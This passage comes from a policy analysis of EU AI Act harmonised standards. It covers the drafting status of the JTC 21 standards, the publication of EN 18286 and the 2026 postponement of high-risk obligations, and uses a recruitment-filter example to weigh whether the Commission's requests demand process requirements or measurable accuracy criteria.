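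The shortcut also changes when the Commission checks the drafts. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commission was to assess them before the enquiry rather than at the end. That makes sense if the text will not change afterwards, but it means the main assessment comes before the public can point out defects.

### Where each standard stands

The quality management standard was finished first. It completed its public enquiry in January 2026, when, according to Nannini and colleagues, six other main drafts had yet to enter theirs. On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that it had published the reference to the standard, EN 18286:2026, in the Official Journal, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported. Two days later the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, described all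 the other standards as still under development.

The table combines the documents that Nannini and colleagues list with the Parliament's account of their status. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Area | Main documents | Status, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk management | prEN 18228 | In development |
| 2. Data | prEN 18284 on dataset quality; prEN 18283 on bias | In development |
| 3. Logging | prEN 18229-1; prEN ISO/IEC 24970 in support | In development |
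| 4. Transparency | prEN 18229-1 | In development |
| 5. Human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | In development |
| 6. Accuracy | prEN 18229-2; separate drafts on testing language and vision systems | In development |
| 7. Robustness | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| 8. Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
| 9. Quality management | EN 18286 | Published and cited in the Official Journal |
| 10. Conformity assessment | No dedicated draft in Nannini and colleagues' list | In development |

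The one finished standard, EN 18286, supports Article 17, which Article 40's presumption of conformity for high-risk systems does not cover. None of the main standards for the essential requirements was ready. EN 18286 took about a year from the start of its enquiry to its citation in the Official Journal. Even without a formal vote, a draft that entered its enquiry at the end of 2026 might well not reach the Journal until the second half of 2027.

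### The law moves instead

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the obligations. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It lists the delayed standards as one reason for the change, along with missing common specifications and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities.

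For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, the date moves by a year to 2 August 2028. Both dates are fixed, so if JTC 21 is late again, providers will have to comply without the standards.

Each month of postponement also adds private-sector systems that may never have to meet the essential requirements. If one unit of a type and model is lawfully on the market before the relevant date, later units are exempt as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

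The regulation changed some of the articles that CEN and CENELEC must cover under the request. The rule on using sensitive personal data to detect bias moved from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. The simplified form for technical documentation, previously for small firms, is now also available to somewhat larger companies. The rule that quality management should be proportionate to a provider's size already applied to every provider, but now specifically mentions both groups. Drafts based on the 2024 text need checking on these points. Machinery now falls under its own regulation for most purposes, but manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's standards until machinery standards on AI exist.

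The European Parliament and Council also required the Commission to ask the standards bodies, "without undue delay", for documents that help companies comply with the AI Act and the product laws in Annex I together. Under recital 21, these documents should build on harmonised standards already cited in the Journal, so most of that work will have to wait for JTC 21.

EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the Commission also proposed wider reforms in October to make the standardisation system faster. Parliament and the Council would have to adopt any change to the regulation behind that system, and they are unlikely to do so in time to help this request. Until then, Article 41 governs the fallback to common specifications.

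The Commission does not appear to have amended or extended the 2025 request. The European Parliament's October timeline lists the June 2025 update and nothing after it. Unless the Commission extends it, the request will expire on 28 February 2027, nine months before the first high-risk obligations apply. A harmonised standard must be based on a Commission request, so it is doubtful whether a standard adopted after that date would qualify without an extension or a new request.

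## Whether the requests called for process requirements or measurable product criteria

EN 18286, the first standard to reach the Official Journal, covers how a provider runs its organisation and sets no level of performance for an AI system. Whether the remaining standards must set one depends on how the Commission worded its requests.

A process requirement concerns what a provider must do, such as testing the system before release and recording the results. A measurable product criterion concerns the system itself, and a test can show whether the system meets it. For example, the system might have to find at least 80 of every 100 suitable applicants in a specified test.

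The 2023 and 2025 requests both allow either process requirements or measurable product criteria. Neither requires CEN and CENELEC to specify performance numerically, though the 2025 request places more emphasis on results.

### The clauses side by side

The table compares the general clause on specifications in the European Commission's 2023 annexes, translated from the German, with the corresponding clause in the Commission's 2025 request.

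| Point | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted form | Technology-, process- or methodology-based | The same |
| Subject of the specifications | Design and development of AI systems | "Safety and performance requirements" |
| Level of detail | "To the necessary extent", considering the state of the art | Appropriate to ensure compliance with the essential requirements |
| Test procedures and objectively verifiable criteria | "To the necessary extent" | "Where applicable" |

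The word "or" in the first row allows a standard to take the form of process-based specifications alone. The 2025 annex also mentions "process requirements" in its rule on declaring gaps in coverage, so the Commission expected some.

The call for objectively verifiable criteria is only limited evidence that the requests required measurable product criteria. In both versions, the criteria are for assessing compliance with the specifications, and a specification can be a process requirement. If it requires the provider to keep a test record, the existence of the record is an objectively verifiable criterion, and the provider could meet it even if the system were useless.

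The two qualifiers also differ in scope. In the 2023 request, "to the necessary extent" applies to the whole sentence, so it limits both the specifications and the tests. In the 2025 request, "where applicable" limits only the tests, criteria and assessment methods. CEN and CENELEC must therefore always supply specifications detailed enough to ensure compliance. They may still argue that testing doesn't apply in a particular area, though that argument would be hard to make about accuracy.

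The strongest wording in favour of measurable criteria is in recital 7 of the 2025 request, which describes harmonised standards as "technology-neutral and performance-based". A performance-based standard usually sets a result and leaves the method open. For example, it might require a fire door to hold back flames for 30 minutes, whatever the door is made of. If the Commission meant this literally, a standard containing only procedures would not be enough.

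But the recital describes harmonised standards in general, while explaining how they help competition and lower costs. It imposes no duty, unlike the annex, which expressly permits process-based specifications. The recital is a reason to favour results where the annex is unclear, but it cannot override that permission.

The request is worded so loosely that much depends on how the Commission applies it. The Commission's AI Office continuously assesses the draft standards against the request, according to slides on JTC 21 in a Council of the EU document.

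### Accuracy and the filter that rejects everyone

Both requests use "accuracy" broadly to mean the ability to do the intended task. They warn against confusing this with statistical accuracy, which is only one possible metric. In its simplest form, statistical accuracy is the share of correct decisions.

To see why the distinction matters, suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and 100 are suitable. One automated filter rejects everyone, a second passes 200 people, and a third passes everyone.

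| Filter | Correct decisions | Suitable applicants found | Unsuitable applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everyone | 900 of 1,000 | 0 of 100 | 900 of 900 |
| Selects 200 | 860 of 1,000 | 80 of 100 | 780 of 900 |
| Passes everyone | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 900 |

The first filter has a statistical accuracy of 90% and is useless. The second scores only 86%, although it does the job far better.

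Under a process requirement, the provider would choose a metric, explain why it suits recruitment, set a minimum, test the filter and keep the results. How much this helps depends on how the requirement is worded. If it allows any metric, the provider of the first filter can choose statistical accuracy, set a minimum of 85% and pass. If the provider must show that the metric reflects the filter's purpose, the first filter should fail, because a filter that never selects anyone cannot help with selection.

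A measurable criterion would set a required result, such as finding at least 80 of the 100 suitable applicants. The first filter would fail, but the third would pass, so the standard would need a second figure for how many unsuitable applicants a filter must reject. Even two figures might not be enough. If 80 of the suitable applicants are men and 20 are women, the second filter could reach 80 by finding 75 of the men and only 5 of the women. Someone must also decide which applicants in the test count as suitable, perhaps using past hiring decisions that were themselves biased.

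The requests leave most of this open. The 2023 version asked only for a way to declare metrics and levels. The 2025 version goes further, asking for standards that require providers to "select, declare, and reliably measure" them and to validate their effectiveness, considering the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. These are still process requirements, but a provider would struggle to validate 90% statistical accuracy as an effective measure of the first filter.

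Both requests also call for tools and metrics specific to certain systems, to measure accuracy against "suitably defined levels", but only "where justified". Neither request sets a numerical threshold for accuracy or robustness, or specifies who defines the levels. A standard could therefore set a figure such as 80% or require each provider to set its own, and either would satisfy the request.

The Act itself comes closer to requiring numbers, because Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are fixed in advance and appropriate to the system's purpose. The 2025 request requires the risk management standard to cover every element of Article 9, so the standard must address thresholds, though it can still let the provider choose them.

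### What the Commission's researchers expected

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, described the standards it expected in a 2024 policy brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. The brief draws on the final Act and the 2023 request. According to its disclaimer, the views are the authors' own and may not be the Commission's official position, so the brief does not bind CEN and CENELEC.

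The brief's main criticism of international AI standards is that they tend to focus on an organisation's own objectives, as ISO 31000's definition of risk does. In the recruitment example, an employer may worry most about wasting time on interviews with unsuitable people. A filter that rejects everyone removes that risk completely but harms the 100 suitable applicants.

The brief also calls for standards that cover the AI system or product throughout its life, as well as the organisation behind it. They should be prescriptive, because a document that contains only recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity, and a mass of abstract requirements would be "highly counterproductive".

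The JRC asks for process requirements strict enough to expose an unsuitable metric when the provider tries to justify it, rather than for fixed thresholds. It accepts that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system, and says their primary objective should be to ensure that the chosen ones are "demonstrably appropriate and effective". Similarly, for robustness, providers define metrics to suit the system's use and risks, and the standard sets the criteria for choosing measures and the conditions for testing them.

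Other areas allow more direct tests. For logging, the brief suggests a minimum set of items that standards could require generally, such as timestamps, software versions and user decisions. A tester can check a log for these items. For cybersecurity, the brief suggests specific security objectives and tests to verify them, mainly at the level of the whole system, because protections for an individual model or dataset may not be perfectly effective.

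The concern about aims also explains why the Commission wanted something other than ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard on AI management systems. On its question-and-answer page, the Commission accepts that ISO/IEC 42001 helps organisations set up such a system, but finds that its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system the Act requires. The JRC agrees, though it thinks a new standard could refer to some of its clauses. The standard the Commission requested instead is also a process standard, and neither body objects to ISO/IEC 42001 for being one.

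### The case for each kind of requirement

One argument for process requirements is that high-risk systems vary widely. A recruitment filter and a medical device fail in different ways, so a single error rate for both would mean little, and agreeing on a separate figure for every use would take years. The Commission accepted part of this argument in both requests, acknowledging that standards cannot always account for each intended purpose.

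Measurement methods are also immature. Article 15 of the Act directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, which suggests that the legislator thought the existing ones insufficient. The JRC said in 2024 that international standards did not address many modern systems, including those based on generative AI.

How many suitable applicants a filter may wrongly reject is a political choice, like the noise limit for a machine, and so a matter for the legislator. Davis and Schmidt's argument that fairness depends on context supports the same conclusion. But a process requirement leaves the choice to the provider, who has a commercial interest in a lenient limit and even less democratic standing than a standards committee.

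The other weakness of process requirements is that an auditor can confirm that a provider tested its filter without learning whether the filter works well. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) presents EN 18286 as turning legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". Such verification is worthwhile, especially where the alternative is taking the provider's word, but it doesn't measure the quality of the product.

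Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, describe the Act as requiring providers to test their products against harmonised standards before affixing the CE mark, the label that allows a product to circulate freely in the EU. This overstates the duty, since the standards are voluntary, but it reflects an ordinary expectation that product standards contain measurable criteria to test a product against.

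A common test would let an employer compare two filters and let an authority check a provider's results. Without one, each provider can choose which metric to report, and an authority that wants to rebut the presumption of conformity must argue about whether that choice was reasonable. Recital 7 links performance-based standards to equal conditions of competition, which makes most sense if competitors must meet the same criteria.

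Fixed tests also have problems. Providers can tune a system to a known test without improving it for other cases, and a threshold that was demanding when the committee chose it may be easy to meet by the time the standard is published. JTC 21's slow pace so far makes outdated thresholds a serious problem.

The requests allow standards to combine general process requirements for all systems with measurable criteria where good tests exist. This seems the most sensible reading of "where justified". The JRC expected JTC 21's drafts on language and vision systems to provide specific requirements and guidance for some applications. But these drafts group systems by technology, while the harm from an error depends on how a system is used. A single acceptable error rate for language systems would have to suit both a recruitment filter and a tool for assessing asylum claims.

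### What EN 18286 requires

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, the Commission cited the standard in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which the Official Journal published on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as being for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector.

The clauses discussed here come from CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the October 2025 draft for public enquiry. The published wording may differ. For instance, the draft's scope includes "improvement" of the quality management system, but CEN-CENELEC's description of the final standard does not include that word.

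Much of the draft follows Article 17 closely. The provider must identify the legal requirements that apply, adopt a strategy for meeting them, assign responsibilities, control its documents, check its suppliers and monitor its systems after release. For each essential requirement, it must also choose whether to comply through a harmonised standard, common specifications, another standard or its own technical solution. If it chooses either of the last two, it must justify its measures and provide objective evidence that the system complies.

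Several clauses adapt ISO/IEC 42001 to this regulatory purpose, much as the JRC had suggested. The draft also defines quality as the fulfilment of regulatory requirements, whereas ISO 9001, the general standard on quality management, includes customers' expectations. An employer might be pleased with a filter that halved its hiring costs, but its satisfaction would not count as quality under the draft.

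The clause on testing comes closest to a measurable product criterion. Test plans must include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results, and the tests must be reproducible. But the draft leaves the provider to choose the measures. The provider of the filter that rejects everyone could therefore set a limit of 85% correct decisions and pass its own test.

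Other clauses would cause that provider trouble because they require it to translate the law into explicit, verifiable requirements for the system and to validate before release that the system can meet them for its intended purpose. A competent auditor would have grounds to reject the filter, but could not cite a numerical threshold it had missed.

Parts of the process are optional too. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Under the draft, providers "should consider" consulting interested parties about fundamental rights. In an accompanying example, consulting workers and their representatives is "essential" when developing a system to recruit or manage workers. But examples don't create requirements, so a provider could skip the consultation and still conform to the standard.

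The draft standard covers technical documentation only briefly, although the 2025 request relies particularly on this standard for that subject. The draft calls for "comprehensive, detailed, technical and specific information" about each system, but its clause on documentation does not list what the file must contain. Unless the final text or another standard specifies the contents, providers will have to work from the list in Annex IV of the Act.

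The heading of the draft's Annex ZA refers to the "essential requirements", although Article 17 is not one of them. The heading may come from a template, and it cannot widen the presumption of conformity. For the substance of the essential requirements, the draft refers providers to prEN 18228 for risk management and to prEN 18229-2 for further information on testing accuracy.

### Why accuracy and robustness remain open

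The citation of EN 18286 is weak evidence of what the Commission will accept for accuracy or robustness. Article 17 requires a provider to have policies and procedures, so a process standard suits it, but Article 15 requires the system itself to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A provider could carry out every procedure in EN 18286 and still produce a system that does not reach that level.

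For robustness, the Act requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, but sets no level for a standards committee to aim for. A measurable criterion would be easy to invent. For example, a tester could reformat the 1,000 job applications, leave a few minor fields blank and count how many decisions change. The filter that rejects everyone would change no decisions and score perfectly, while the second filter, which uses the applications' contents, might well change some. A robustness score therefore means little without an accuracy score. The European Commission's 2025 request accordingly requires CEN and CENELEC to keep the standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity coherent.

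Under the 2025 request, prEN 18229-2, the unfinished draft on accuracy and robustness, or a companion standard must at least require providers to select, declare, measure and validate their accuracy metrics. JTC 21 can also decide that accuracy levels for particular kinds of system are "justified", but the request does not require it to.
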